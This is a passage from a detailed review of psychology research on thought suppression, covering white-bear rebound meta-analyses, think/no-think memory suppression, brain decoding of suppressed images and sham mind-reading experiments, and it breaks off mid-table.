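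The comparison also affects the result under load. Load makes suppressors think of the target more and concentrators think of it less, so a positive *d* could come from either change or both. That is acceptable in a test of Wegner's theory, but we can't tell from the 0.34 whether a tired person who tries to avoid a thought will have it more often than one who doesn't try.

The studies with and without load differed in other ways. Most of the studies with load never tested the same task without it, so Wang and colleagues were mainly comparing one set of studies with another. The studies that found immediate enhancement under load mostly used indirect measures, such as reaction times. The one study with load that did not find it, by Magee and Zinbarg (2007), asked people to report their own thoughts. Part of the difference between −1.38 and 0.34 may therefore come from the measure rather than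 the load.

Wallaert and colleagues have since found that cognitive load affected people's own reports, which makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to indirect measures. But every student in that experiment was suppressing, so it shows only that load makes suppression less successful, not that suppression backfires.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the rebound occurs regardless of load, as they had predicted, but the evidence is very thin. Only three effect sizes, from a total of 81 people, measured a rebound after suppression under load. Their confidence interval runs from −0.75 to 0.90, which spans a large reduction in target thoughts to a large increase. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the studies with load and those without, but three small samples were very unlikely to reveal one. They say that this estimate is not very reliable.

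### What people report, and what they don't

Most white-bear experiments depend on people noticing their own thoughts and reporting them honestly. Someone who has agreed not to think about a bear may not want to admit how often they failed. Underreporting would make suppression look more successful than it was and could hide immediate enhancement. Once the ban ends, people have less reason to underreport, so the reported count could rise even if the number of thoughts did not.

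Participants may also differ in what they count as a thought of a white bear. Niczyporuk asks whether it means picturing the animal down to its teeth, or whether a fleeting memory of the instruction is enough. Someone who rings the bell for every memory of the instruction will report many more intrusions than someone who waits for a vivid image. If the two groups in an experiment use the same standard on average, these differences only add noise. But suppression might change the standard, since people trying to avoid a thought have a reason to count borderline cases.

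The instruction "try not to think of a white bear" does not specify a method. Mamat and colleagues note that a person could try to block all thoughts for a moment, picture a pink elephant, repeat a tune, or daydream about dinner. These methods take different amounts of effort and may not work equally well. The 1987 experimenters did not check which ones people used, or whether they kept trying for the full five minutes.

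Anderson and Huddleston also criticize the instruction for naming the thing people should avoid, since remembering not to think of a white bear involves thinking of the bear. In the think/no-think procedure, by contrast, people see only a reminder of the memory they are to block. Niczyporuk accepts that naming the bear makes suppression harder, but points out that people in everyday life usually know which thought they want to avoid. An experiment that never named the target would avoid this problem but would be less like everyday suppression, such as trying not to think about an ex.

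Indirect measures avoid some of these problems because people have less control over them. Giuliano and Wicha (2010) had people suppress a word and recorded their brains' electrical responses and their reports of having the thought. The researchers interpreted the brain responses as evidence that a word's meaning becomes active even while people are suppressing it. This supports Wegner's claim that watching for a thought makes it more accessible.

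When a study recorded both people's reports and their brain responses, Wang and colleagues used only the reports. Their analysis therefore excludes some of the evidence most favorable to Wegner, at least for the period of suppression.

To explain why unwanted thoughts return to awareness, indirect measures should track something people experience. Niczyporuk found that studies using these measures typically confirm the ironic effects but often don't check whether the measures correlate with reported thoughts. When researchers do check, they often don't find the expected correlation. Either people miss or hide many of their intrusions, or a thought can become more accessible without coming to mind more often.

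Studies have generally measured the rebound only briefly, for as long as the suppression lasted, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody knows whether it persists beyond about ten minutes. A rebound that fades in a quarter of an hour would be a minor nuisance, but for suppression to feed an obsession, the rebound would have to last for days or build up with each new attempt.

### Is the case for Wegner strong enough?

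Wegner's supporters can cite rebounds with white bears, emotional memories, stereotypes, pain and food, and all three meta-analyses found a rebound before any correction for bias. The pattern under load is harder to dismiss, because it is unusual, Wegner's theory predicted it, and the tests found no sign of small-study bias in it.

But there were only seven such effect sizes, so the failure to detect bias in them is only weak evidence that there is none. When Wang and colleagues applied the PET correction to these seven, the estimate was 0.64, too imprecise to exclude zero.

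In the December 2025 review, Niczyporuk concluded that the paradoxical effects "have not been convincingly demonstrated" in healthy people. This seems right for the rebound. The average effect is small, nearly half of the results contradict it, and it depends on the smaller studies, so it is not a sound basis for telling people that suppression makes a thought come back stronger. A rebound may still exist, because the confidence interval around the uncorrected estimate includes effects large enough to matter, and the correction is too unreliable to rule them out.

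The verdict is less fair to immediate enhancement under load. Niczyporuk acknowledges that this effect may occur, and the evidence for it, interpreted carefully, is better than the evidence for the rebound. When people are mentally busy, a thought they are trying to suppress can become more accessible than one they are trying to keep in mind. It is still unclear whether they also become aware of the suppressed thought more often than if they had left it alone.

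### Replications from 2020 to 2026

Niczyporuk has since repeated the white-bear procedure at the University of Bialystok in Poland, in a study published online in September 2026. *Psychology says suppressing thoughts doesn't have to backfire* (Villellas, 2026) reports that suppression worked while people were doing it, with no rebound afterward. The study included a preliminary phase before suppression, which earlier studies had often omitted. This phase gives researchers a baseline for each person, so they can tell whether two groups already differed before suppression.

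Niczyporuk also reports strong Bayesian evidence against a rebound. An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect simply because a study is too small. A Bayesian analysis can do more, by comparing how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is no rebound / probability of the data if there is a rebound

A factor above 10 counts as strong evidence by a common convention, but the factor depends on how large a rebound the second hypothesis assumes. Data that are strong evidence against a large rebound may be only weak evidence against one of 0.19, because a rebound that small would produce almost the same counts as no rebound.

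The study also tested Wegner's mechanism and found that suppressed thoughts did not become more accessible, and that accessibility was unrelated to how often people reported the thought. Niczyporuk argues that motivation explains the results better than an ironic monitor does. These results are the most direct recent evidence against Wegner's mechanism, but they come from one laboratory.

The Groningen thesis also found no rebound. Scheibner and five other students had 61 first-year psychology students suppress or express thoughts of a white whale instead of a white bear, which many participants might have recognized. Each period lasted nine minutes, with somber or neutral music playing in the first. The experiment repeated a 1991 study by Wenzlaff and colleagues, who had claimed that a suppressed thought becomes linked to the mood in which people suppress it, so that each can bring back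 the other.

This result deserves little weight. The team had calculated that it needed at least 119 people, and one of its four groups had only nine. More seriously, people told to suppress the whale did not report significantly fewer whale thoughts during suppression than people told to express them. If the instruction had little effect on what people thought about, there may have been no suppression to cause a rebound.

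A much larger test may settle the question. The Association for Psychological Science's *Invitation to Participate in a Multilab Registered Replication Report* describes a project in which laboratories in many countries would run the same two experiments on the ironic effects of suppression. Deming Wang of James Cook University Singapore, the first author of the 2020 meta-analysis, leads the project. The journal accepted the plan in principle before the researchers collected any data, so failing to find the effects would not prevent publication.

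By mid-December 2022, 27 laboratories had expressed interest, and the organizers hoped for 50. Each laboratory had to test at least 80 people per experiment, so 50 would provide at least 4,000. If half of those people suppressed the thought and half did not, that would be enough to measure an effect of 0.19 to within about 0.06. No results appear to have come out by December 2026.

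## Experiments in which suppression makes people forget

In white-bear experiments, researchers test whether a thought comes back more often after people have pushed it away. But in 2001, two psychologists at the University of Oregon used a different method and reported that people who repeatedly kept a memory out of mind later found it harder to recall. Psychologists call this effect suppression-induced forgetting.

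### One word pair from start to finish

Anderson and Green (2001), in *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control*, taught students 40 pairs of loosely related words, such as "ordeal" and "roach". The students practiced until they could recall the second word when shown the first for at least half the pairs.

In the think/no-think phase that followed, students had to block the second word of some pairs. When "ordeal" appeared on the screen, for example, a student might have to keep looking at it for four seconds without letting "roach" come to mind. Saying "roach" aloud set off a beep. For other pairs, the student had to say the second word as quickly as possible. About two-thirds of the trials required an answer, so answering became a habit that the student had to override for "ordeal".

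Students blocked some words once, some 8 times and some 16 times. The baseline was a separate set of word pairs that they neither blocked nor practiced.

In the final test, the experimenters lifted the ban and asked the students to recall every word. Half of the students began with the original cues, such as "ordeal", and the rest began with cues not used in the earlier phases, such as "insect r___".

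Students recalled blocked words less often than baseline words, and the more often they had blocked a word, the worse they recalled it. This happened with both kinds of cue in three experiments, each with 32 students. After seeing "ordeal" 16 times, students remembered "roach" less well than words they had received no reminders of, even though one might expect repeated reminders to refresh the memory.

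In the second experiment, Anderson and Green encouraged guessing and paid for correct answers. The forgetting remained, which suggests that the students weren't just withholding "roach" because of the earlier ban. In the third, they told students that trying not to think about something makes people think about it more, so memory for the blocked words should improve. Most students believed this, but they still forgot. In a fourth experiment, 16 students recalled "roach" silently and only refrained from saying it. They showed no such forgetting, so the effect seems to come from keeping the word out of mind, not from leaving it unsaid.

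### How much people forget

Anderson and Green plotted recall on graphs without printing the percentages, so later studies give a clearer idea of the size of the effect. In *Tracking the intrusion of unwanted memories into awareness with event-related potentials*, people recalled 95% of baseline words and 89.7% of blocked words. Dividing this 5.3-point difference by the standard deviation of recall for blocked words, 8.3 points, gives a *d* of about 0.64. A positive *d* here means more forgetting, whereas in the white-bear analyses it meant more target thoughts.

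That effect is larger than usual. *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025) combined 500 effects from 120 studies and found an average *d* between about 0.20 and 0.40. When tested with the original cue, people recalled about 6% fewer blocked words than baseline words. At that rate, someone who blocks a dozen words forgets fewer than one of them as a result.

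*Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders* (Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), an earlier and smaller meta-analysis, compared healthy people with people who had psychological disorders or scored high on related questionnaires. It included 96 effects from 25 studies, all from memory tests that used the original cue.

| Group | People | *d* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
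| Healthy | 687 | 0.28 (0.14 to 0.43) |
| Anxious, including post-traumatic stress disorder | 90 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) |
| Depressed, including people prone to rumination | 324 | 0.05 (−0.19 to 0.29) |
| Habitual repressors | 78 | 0.42 (0.32 to 0.52) |

The anxious group remembered blocked words slightly better than baseline words. This is the closest these experiments come to showing that suppression backfires, but the estimate comes from only five studies. The depressed group showed no clear effect in either direction. Its forgetting was 0.23 smaller than healthy people's, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

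These comparisons don't show whether a disorder weakens people's ability to suppress memories or a weak ability makes the disorder worse, two possibilities that Mamat and colleagues raise.

Stramaccia and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias may have inflated the estimate for healthy people. According to Niczyporuk, most of the tests in the larger meta-analysis found no sign of such bias, which gives suppression-induced forgetting a better record than the rebound. Michael Anderson, who helped invent the procedure, co-wrote that meta-analysis.

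### Is the memory itself weaker?

A student shown "ordeal" might fail to recall "roach" even though the memory of "roach" is intact. To avoid thinking of "roach", the student may have thought about a courtroom whenever "ordeal" appeared, so "ordeal" now brings a courtroom to mind instead. Or the link between "ordeal" and "roach" may have worn away. In either case, the cue "insect r___" should still bring back "roach", because that cue doesn't depend on the link with "ordeal".

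If blocking weakens the memory of "roach" itself, students should have more trouble recalling the word whichever cue they see. Anderson and Green found about as much forgetting with new cues as with the original ones. They concluded that people inhibit the memory itself.

Later results with new cues are less consistent. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger* (Hulbert and Anderson, 2018) compared people with more and less traumatic histories in two experiments. The table shows how many words they recalled without blocking and after blocking each word 16 times.

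| Experiment and group | Original cue: baseline → blocked | New cue: baseline → blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1, less trauma | 79% → 74% | 74% → 80% |
| 1, more trauma | 81% → 70% | 78% → 73% |
| 2, less trauma | 78% → 73% | 51% → 51% |
| 2, more trauma | 82% → 73% | 59% → 50% |

With the original cue, recall fell in all four groups, by an average of 7.5 points. With a new cue, it fell in two groups, stayed the same in one and rose in one, for an average drop of 2 points.

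Clark (2021) found a similar contrast in a master's thesis, an early version of the large meta-analysis. The average effect was 0.29 with the original cue and 0.24 with a new one, but the results with new cues varied more. Clark estimated that the true effect in a similar study could lie between −0.06 and 0.61 with the original cue, and between −0.20 and 0.79 with a new one.

How people block a memory also matters. Some experimenters tell them to stop the memory without replacing it (direct suppression), while others tell them to think of something else (thought substitution). In Clark's analysis, substitution produced more forgetting than direct suppression with the original cue (0.45 against 0.36), but almost none with a new cue (0.06 against 0.21). We'd expect this if a substitute interferes only when people start from the original cue, such as "ordeal".

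Substitution also worked better when experimenters supplied the substitute (0.58) than when people had to invent their own (0.31). A single distractor that people use repeatedly may compete better with the unwanted thought, as with the red Volkswagen in the second white-bear experiment.

### Whether blocked memories leak into later thought

A memory that people can't recall on request might still influence their thinking, as Freud believed repressed memories do. Wang, Luppi and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering unconscious persistence*, tested this with word puzzles. In one puzzle, the words were "measure", "worm" and "video", and the solution was "tape", which goes with all three.

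Before solving the puzzles, thirty people learned word pairs such as "nylon" and "tape", then blocked the second word of some pairs ten times each. The experimenters told them that this part tested attention and that the puzzles were a separate test of creativity. The solutions to the 60 puzzles were 12 blocked words, 12 baseline words, and 36 words that people had not studied.

People solved more puzzles when the solution was a baseline word than when it was an unstudied word, presumably because they had seen the baseline word recently. This advantage disappeared for blocked words. Only six people noticed that some solutions came from the earlier task, and excluding those six people hardly changed the results.

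This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that suppression leaves a thought unusually accessible. But people did the puzzles after suppression and without added cognitive load, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence that a thought becomes more accessible while people suppress it under load. Blocking also didn't make a word harder to think of than one people had never studied.

Suppression did not erase the memory either. In a second experiment with 60 people, half received a hint that words from the earlier task might solve the puzzles. People again did worse on blocked words, but only if they had not received the hint. Yingying Wang and colleagues suggest that people who had seen "nylon" ten times while blocking "tape" could easily remember "nylon" and use it to recall "tape". If so, people may still use the old cues even when a test gives them new ones.

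### How the brain might stop a memory

Anderson and Huddleston (2012), in *Towards a Cognitive and Neurobiological Model of Motivated Forgetting*, compare stopping a memory to stopping a movement. Anderson once knocked a potted plant off a windowsill and reached out to catch it, but stopped just in time when he realized it was a cactus. A reminder can likewise set off a memory almost automatically, and people may stop it with some of the same brain mechanisms that stop a hand.

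In the proposed mechanism, seeing "ordeal" begins to activate the memory of "roach" through the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in recalling events. Regions in the right prefrontal cortex then send a signal that reduces activity in the hippocampus, so the memory doesn't reach awareness. Anderson and Hanslmayr (2014) propose in *Neural mechanisms of motivated forgetting* that this signal also reduces activity in other parts of the cortex. Thought substitution seems to depend more on the left prefrontal cortex, which helps select one memory over another.

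Brain scans fit this account. Niczyporuk reports that hippocampal activity falls below baseline while people block a memory, and that activity in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus predicts how much they later forget. But a scan can't prove that one region is inhibiting another. People may also reminisce while they wait between trials, which would raise the baseline and make the drop look larger.

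In Wegner's theory, people suppressing a thought have to keep watching for it. Someone blocking "roach" when reminded of it by "ordeal" must still notice if "roach" comes to mind, but may not have to watch for it between reminders.

Damping the hippocampus may also disrupt the storage of new memories, because the brain needs the hippocampus for that too. Experimenters have tested this by showing people unrelated items during the think/no-think phase. People later remember these items less well if they saw them around the time they tried to block a memory. Researchers call this effect the amnesic shadow. Someone who blocks a painful memory while a new colleague is introducing themselves might later forget the colleague's name.

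### Training people to suppress their fears

*Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (Mamat and Anderson, 2023) tested whether forgetting a fear is useful. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 120 adults from 16 countries trained online for three days. One group practiced blocking thoughts about things they feared might happen, and the other practiced blocking neutral thoughts.

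Mamat and Anderson looked for paradoxical increases in people's fears after suppression training and found none. People remembered the suppressed fears less well and found them less vivid and upsetting. They also reported less anxiety and depression, and the improvement in depression lasted at least three months.

Mamat and colleagues also report that people who probably had post-traumatic stress disorder still benefited after three months, but only if they had practiced suppressing negative thoughts. More than 80% of participants said they had kept using the technique in their own lives.

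Both groups practiced suppression, so the study can't show how much people would have improved without training. For people with traumatic stress, the benefits depended on which thoughts they blocked. Time alone doesn't easily explain that difference, but they may have expected more from a treatment aimed at their fears. Stramaccia and colleagues, by contrast, found no reliable forgetting in anxious or depressed people, even when experimenters told them exactly how to block a memory. Several days of practice may teach a skill that people can't learn in one session, but other laboratories need to test the training before anyone recommends it over exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately face their fears.

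### Failures to replicate

*Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm* (Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues, 2006) reports three experiments modeled on the original that did not find the forgetting effect. *Suppression induced forgetting* (Wiechert and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered study of 150 people, tested online with an experimenter present. The effect was 0.03 with the original cue (confidence interval −0.13 to 0.20) and 0.06 with a new one. The interval for the original cue is narrow enough to cast doubt on an effect of the usual size, at least online.

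In a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, Herholz writes that Wiechert and colleagues did find significant forgetting when they repeated the experiment in a laboratory. People may follow such demanding instructions less carefully at home. Someone who suspects a memory test is coming could rehearse "roach" while appearing to block it.

*Task compliance predicts suppression-induced forgetting in a large sample* (Liu, Hulbert and colleagues, 2021) found that people who followed the instructions more closely forgot more. This could explain some of the failures, but compliance is a risky explanation after the fact. People who find a memory hard to block may give up trying, so excluding them could leave mainly those who are good at suppression.

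Suppression also seems to affect whether people recall a word more than how quickly they recall it. Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026), in *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up Later Recall*, found that suppressing a memory did not slow later recall. If suppression gradually weakened every suppressed memory, we might expect people to take longer to recall the suppressed words they still remembered.

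Jonathan Fawcett and colleagues organized a larger test across many laboratories and registered the plan in 2023. The laboratories will test both avoiding a thought and substituting another, according to *Controlling unwanted memories* (2021), a web page about the project. Niczyporuk described the project as still under way in December 2025, and no results appear to have come out by December 2026.

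### Why the two procedures disagree

Part of the disagreement disappears if the rebound is as doubtful as the pooled evidence suggests. The two procedures also produce similar results during suppression. People suppressing the thought in white-bear experiments usually have it less often than people concentrating on it, and people in think/no-think experiments have fewer intrusions as they practice. Niczyporuk points out that people who have more intrusions in one procedure also tend to have more in the other.

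Think/no-think and white-bear experiments measure very different things after suppression. In a think/no-think experiment, people try to recall a word, and the experimenter checks the answer. In a white-bear experiment, people report how often they think about something they already know well and aren't expected to forget. A memory could become harder to retrieve on purpose and still come to mind uninvited, so forgetting in one procedure doesn't rule out a rebound in the other. The word puzzles come closer to testing uninvited thoughts, and blocked words came to mind less often in them.

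People block "roach" for only a few seconds at a time, but they have to avoid the bear for several minutes, and their effort can easily lapse in that time. Stramaccia and colleagues cite evidence that people have more intrusions when they block a memory for longer. Think/no-think participants also block about a dozen words, so no single word becomes as important as the bear.

Clark and colleagues found more forgetting for autobiographical memories and worries about the future than for words or pictures. So the effect isn't limited to new and trivial material, such as the pair "ordeal" and "roach", which people learn only minutes before blocking it.

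The instructions differ too. Anderson and Huddleston argue that the main problem with the white-bear procedure is that its instruction names the bear, so remembering the instruction brings the bear to mind. A student who blocks "roach" is told not to think about the word that goes with "ordeal" when "ordeal" appears. This rule is easier because the student can remember and follow it without keeping "roach" in mind.

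Niczyporuk objects that suppression can work even when the target is named, because people in white-bear experiments often succeed while they are trying. Once "roach" comes to mind, students know exactly what they are avoiding, yet they can still push it out and later forget it. Naming the target may therefore make suppression harder without making it impossible. An experimenter could test this by changing only the instruction, telling half the students not to think about "the word that goes with ordeal" and the other half not to think about "roach". If Anderson and Huddleston are right, the second group should have more intrusions and forget less.

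## Experiments in which thoughts are read, hidden or believed to be read

In most white-bear and think/no-think experiments, researchers rely on participants to report their own intrusions. With a brain scanner, researchers could check those reports and might find thoughts that participants don't notice. Being scanned could also change what people think about, whether or not the scanner works. Researchers have mostly studied these two possibilities separately, using real scanners for the first and fake ones for the second.

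### Reading a suppressed image

Koenig-Robert and Pearson (2020), in *Decoding Nonconscious Thought Representations during Successful Thought Suppression*, looked for traces in the brain of thoughts that people had managed to suppress. They prompted people with a fruit or a vegetable to picture or keep out of mind, while a functional MRI scanner measured blood oxygen, which changes where neurons are active. A machine-learning program could tell the brain patterns for the fruit from those for the vegetable, according to the University of New South Wales press release *Can't get you outta my head* (2020).

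Cosmos' *“Hidden” thoughts in visual part of brain* reports that eight people were confident they had kept an image out of their minds, but their scans still contained traces of it. Pearson said that the visual cortex, which is responsible for mental imagery, seemed to be "producing thoughts without their awareness". If that is right, a scanner could detect a thought that the person never noticed.

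But the traces may not be thoughts in the ordinary sense. To follow the instruction, people had to take in the prompt and remember which object to avoid, and either could leave a pattern specific to that object. Wegner's monitoring process could leave one too, because it needs some representation of its target. A scanner that picked up this representation would flag people who were guarding against a thought as readily as people who were having it. Comparing them with a group that saw the same prompt and then did something unrelated would show how much of the pattern comes from just the prompt, and whether suppressing the image keeps it more active than leaving it alone.

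Detecting a trace of a thought in brain scans is also much easier than reliably identifying the thought. A program that guessed between two objects would be right half the time. If a program were right 60% of the time over many trials, the scans would clearly contain information about the object, but the program would still be wrong 40% of the time. A program that chooses only between fruit and vegetable also never has to recognize when a person is thinking of neither.

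Researchers have more reason to trust a decoder when they can check it against what people report, which they can't do for thoughts that nobody noticed. Gagnepain and colleagues tested a decoder this way on recordings of the brain's electrical activity during a memory suppression task. They trained it on separate recordings of visual activity that mimicked either a scene suddenly entering awareness or someone deliberately exploring it. The decoder identified reported intrusions at a rate better than chance, and it did better after training on the sudden kind.

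Other electrical recordings suggest that suppression can clear a trace. When people blocked memories of unpleasant scenes, the activity specific to each scene weakened about half a second after the reminder appeared and was gone by 1.2 seconds. This may not conflict with the fruit and vegetable results, because those prompts named what people had to avoid, whereas the reminders only hinted at the scenes. Electrical recordings from the scalp may also miss faint patterns that MRI can detect.

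Either way, a trace in the brain doesn't show that suppression is useless. UNSW's *Don't even think about it* (2019), a press release on an earlier behavioral study, quotes Pearson as saying that using brute force not to think about a cigarette or a drink "simply won't work", because the thought is still in the brain. But suppression's usefulness to a smoker depends on whether the trace leads to craving or smoking, and a pattern in the visual cortex doesn't show whether it does.

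A scanner might even predict a thought before the person has it. In *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement* (2019), Koenig-Robert and Pearson let people choose freely which of two images to picture. Activity in visual, frontal and deeper areas of the brain predicted the image better than chance up to 11 seconds before people chose. The brain had not necessarily decided by then, because an existing lean toward one image would also make the choice predictable, even if people could still choose the other. Punishing people based on these predictions would therefore sometimes mean punishing them for thoughts they were never going to have.

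A scanner's mistakes would matter more if someone had to live with it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a scanner checks a person for a forbidden thought every ten seconds for an hour, and the thought is present in 6 of the 360 checks. If the scanner catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will raise about 5 correct alarms and 18 false ones. If the person hears the alarms, each false one will remind them of a thought they weren't having.

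### When thinking "apple" could shock a stranger

A fake scanner can also affect people who believe it works. In *Thought–action fusion as a causal factor in the development of intrusions*, Rassin, Merckelbach and colleagues (1999) used a sham EEG machine, which appeared to record electrical activity from the scalp. They told 19 people that the machine could detect the word "apple" in their thoughts, and that thinking it could give another person an electric shock. Another 26 people served as a comparison group. In a short questionnaire after 15 minutes in the laboratory, people who thought they might cause shocks reported more thoughts of the word, more discomfort and more resistance to the thought than the comparison group did.

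They could also prevent a shock by pressing a button within a couple of seconds of thinking "apple". Sillence (2010) reports in *An experimental manipulation of thought-action fusion in children* that they pressed it 5.2 times on average, after about half of their intrusions. That implies roughly ten thoughts of apples in 15 minutes.

Sillence reports effect sizes of 0.9 for intrusions and 1.4 for efforts to avoid the thought. If these are Cohen's *d*, about 82% of the people threatened with causing shocks had more intrusions than the comparison group's average, and about 92% made more effort to avoid the thought. Both effects are far larger than the pooled rebound of 0.19 in white-bear experiments. Because the study had only 45 people, the true effect on intrusions could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.5.

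Later accounts disagree about what the comparison group was told, and the explanation for the difference depends on it. According to Sillence, the experimenters told this group that the machine could pick up their thoughts and that they could think of anything, including apples. Hezel, Stewart and colleagues, in *Clarifying the thought-action fusion bias in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, write that the group was told not to think of an apple. If Sillence is right, only the group threatened with a shock had a reason to suppress the thought, so suppression could explain the extra intrusions. If Hezel and colleagues are right, both groups were trying to suppress it, so the extra intrusions must have come from the threat of a shock.

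In both accounts, everyone believed that the machine could read their thoughts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that belief. To use the button, people also had to keep checking whether they had just thought of an apple. In Wegner's theory, such checking brings a thought back, but here the experimenters had asked for it. They also measured intrusions only while the threat lasted. To find a rebound, they would have had to keep counting after switching off the machine.

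### A belief that the experiment made reasonable

Rassin and colleagues wanted to test the effects of thought-action fusion, the belief that having a thought is like acting on it. Hezel and colleagues distinguish two forms. In the moral form, someone believes that thinking about killing a person is as wrong as killing them. In the likelihood form, someone believes that thinking about something bad makes it more likely to happen. Both forms are common in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

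In the sham-EEG experiment, however, the likelihood form was a reasonable belief for anyone who trusted the experimenters' story that thinking of the word "apple" could hurt someone. This may be why participants' earlier scores on a thought-action fusion questionnaire didn't predict how many intrusions they had or how much discomfort they felt, although a group of 19 is also too small to reveal anything but a strong relationship. The experimenters also didn't measure how firmly people believed the story.

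Sillence describes an experiment by Zucker and colleagues (2002) in which people wrote a sentence designed to trigger thought-action fusion. Those who had received an educational message about thought-action fusion were less anxious afterward than those given a placebo message. The educational message presumably helped by correcting a mistaken belief. If people really were punished for thoughts that a scanner detected, their fear would be accurate and the same reassurance would be false.

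### The same watching, with and without a penalty

Myers and Wells (2013), in *An experimental manipulation of metacognition*, made a cleaner comparison using 64 students, half with many obsessional symptoms and half with few. All the students wore a sham EEG cap that could supposedly detect thoughts about drinking. The experimenters told everyone that they might hear an unpleasant noise. They told half of each group that thoughts about drinking could set it off, and the other half that the noise was unrelated to their thoughts.

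InThinking's *Myers and Wells (2013)*, a summary for psychology students, describes how the experimenters made this believable. The participants watched three short videos about drinking water while a researcher pretended to check that the machine was responding. They then sat and thought for four minutes. The experimenters had excluded neuroscience students, who might have known that an EEG can't do this. Afterward, the participants generally said they had believed the story, to a similar degree in both conditions.

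| Students | Average intrusions when thoughts could trigger the noise | Average intrusions when the noise was unrelated to thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Many obsessional symptoms | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Few obsessional symptoms | 5.75 | 5.0 |

Among students with many obsessional symptoms, the supposed penalty nearly doubled the number of intrusions. These students also felt more discomfort and spent longer thinking about the intrusions. The penalty made little difference to how often students with few symptoms thought about drinking. The experimenters assigned the penalty at random, so it probably caused the extra intrusions in the first group. They couldn't assign obsessional symptoms at random, so some other difference between the two groups may explain why only one reacted.

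The result also looks less dramatic when the two groups are compared within each condition. Under the penalty, they averaged almost the same number of intrusions (6.5 and 5.75). The difference was larger without it, when students with many symptoms had fewer intrusions than the others (3.3 against 5.0). Each average comes from about 16 students, so part of this pattern could be chance. Another experiment would be needed to show whether obsessional people are especially sensitive to a penalty, or whether this group happened to think unusually little about drinking when there was no penalty.

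The penalty made both kinds of student try harder to control their thoughts, but those with few symptoms did not have many more intrusions. This counts somewhat against the idea that trying to avoid a thought generally brings it back, at least in people under no other mental load. The result is consistent with Wegner's theory, which predicts that suppression backfires mainly under load.

Everyone thought the machine could detect their thoughts, so we can attribute the difference between conditions to the penalty. But the experiment had no students without a cap, so we can't tell what effect being watched had. Like the apple experiment, it also had no later period in which to look for a rebound.

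### Effort, distress and a magic helmet

The people in the apple experiment may have been uncomfortable because they were fighting the thought, or because they feared hurting someone. Rassin (2001), in *The contribution of thought–action fusion and thought suppression*, tried to separate these explanations. Rassin gave 40 healthy volunteers a disturbing thought, then randomly assigned 21 of them to suppress it. In the usual version of this task, people write a sentence such as "I hope ____ is in a car accident", filling in the name of someone they love, and then imagine it happening.

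Rassin expected suppression to make people feel worse, but the suppressors gave lower ratings on several scales of feelings such as anxiety, guilt and responsibility. Suppression therefore seems to have brought some relief, at least in the short run. This makes it less likely that suppression alone caused the discomfort in the apple experiment, but it doesn't show whether suppression caused the extra intrusions.

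Researchers also ask people to write a sentence much more often than they pretend to read minds. *The many manifestations of magical thinking*, a 2026 systematic review, covers 191 studies, 25 of which induced thought-action fusion or intrusive thoughts, typically by having people write a sentence. Sillence points out that this task has its own weakness, because imagining a loved one in a car crash is unpleasant whatever people believe about the power of thoughts.

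Sillence adapted the apple experiment for 85 children aged 9 to 11, without the electric shocks. The children put on a helmet and tried to turn pictures on a computer screen red by thinking hard about the color. For half of them, the pictures did turn red. Then all the children heard that certain thoughts might damage the computer, and that they could press a button if they were worried about a thought. Those who had seen the pictures change believed more strongly in the power of their thoughts and tried harder to control them, but they did not press the button more often and were no more anxious.

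In *An experimental manipulation of thought-action fusion in children*, Peterkin (2012) refined the experiment and ran it with 100 children, again convincing one group that the helmet worked. The groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, button-pressing, responsibility or even thought control. Children in both groups tried to control their thoughts.

These results are a poor test of whether punishing a thought makes it return. Sillence avoided naming a dangerous thought because doing so would encourage suppression. The children therefore had no specific thought to avoid, and the experimenters had none to count. All the children also wore the helmet and heard the warning. The groups differed only in whether they had seen the pictures respond to them, and a child who had not seen this might still not have wanted to risk breaking the computer.

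### Keeping a secret from another person

Wegner and colleagues extended the theory of thought suppression to hiding thoughts from other people, with work on secrecy (Lane and Wegner, 1995) and on people who conceal a stigma in an interview (Smart and Wegner, 1999). They reasoned that someone afraid of letting a secret slip may try not to think about it, and then have to watch for thoughts of it. Harvard University's page on Wegner's research also suggests that suppression may be the starting point of an obsession rather than a response to one.

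An interviewer can hear words and see expressions but can't detect a private thought, so a person can think about a secret constantly and still keep it. Trying not to think about the secret is only one way to hide it from an interviewer, but it would be the only way to hide it from a scanner that could read thoughts.

Interviews also make it hard to tell what brings a secret to mind, because the interviewer's attention, the effort to hide the secret and questions that touch on it all occur together. To separate these possible causes, an experimenter would need some people who discuss the same secret openly and others who try not to think about it while alone. To look for a rebound, the experimenter would also have to keep counting thoughts of the secret after there was no longer anything to hide.

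Michael Slepian has found that people's minds wander to their secrets more often than they actively conceal them. This suggests that a secret can keep coming to mind without scrutiny. Suppression may still contribute, because someone may try to suppress a secret while alone. But people also tend to keep secrets about things that matter to them, such as an affair or a debt, and would probably think about these often even if everyone knew.

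Self-awareness may have some of the same effects as an observer. Macrae, Bodenhausen and Milne (1998) studied whether people who are more aware of themselves suppress stereotypes without being asked to, and whether the stereotypes later return. Of these studies of hiding and self-control, this one is the most relevant to rebound because it covers what happens after suppression as well as during it. Nobody tells people what to avoid, so reactance to an order could not explain a return. Any return would still have to be weighed against the mixed evidence for rebound in other studies, and self-awareness is different from knowing that someone else can read your thoughts.

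### Separating the scanner from the suppression

The sham mind-reading experiments share a gap that becomes obvious when we set out what each one varied.

| Experiment | Who was supposedly being read | What differed between the groups | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rassin and colleagues, apple | Both groups | The threat of a shock, and possibly the instruction to avoid the thought | Intrusions, discomfort and resistance over 15 minutes |
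| Myers and Wells, drinking | All groups | Whether thoughts could trigger the noise | Intrusions, discomfort and effort over 4 minutes |
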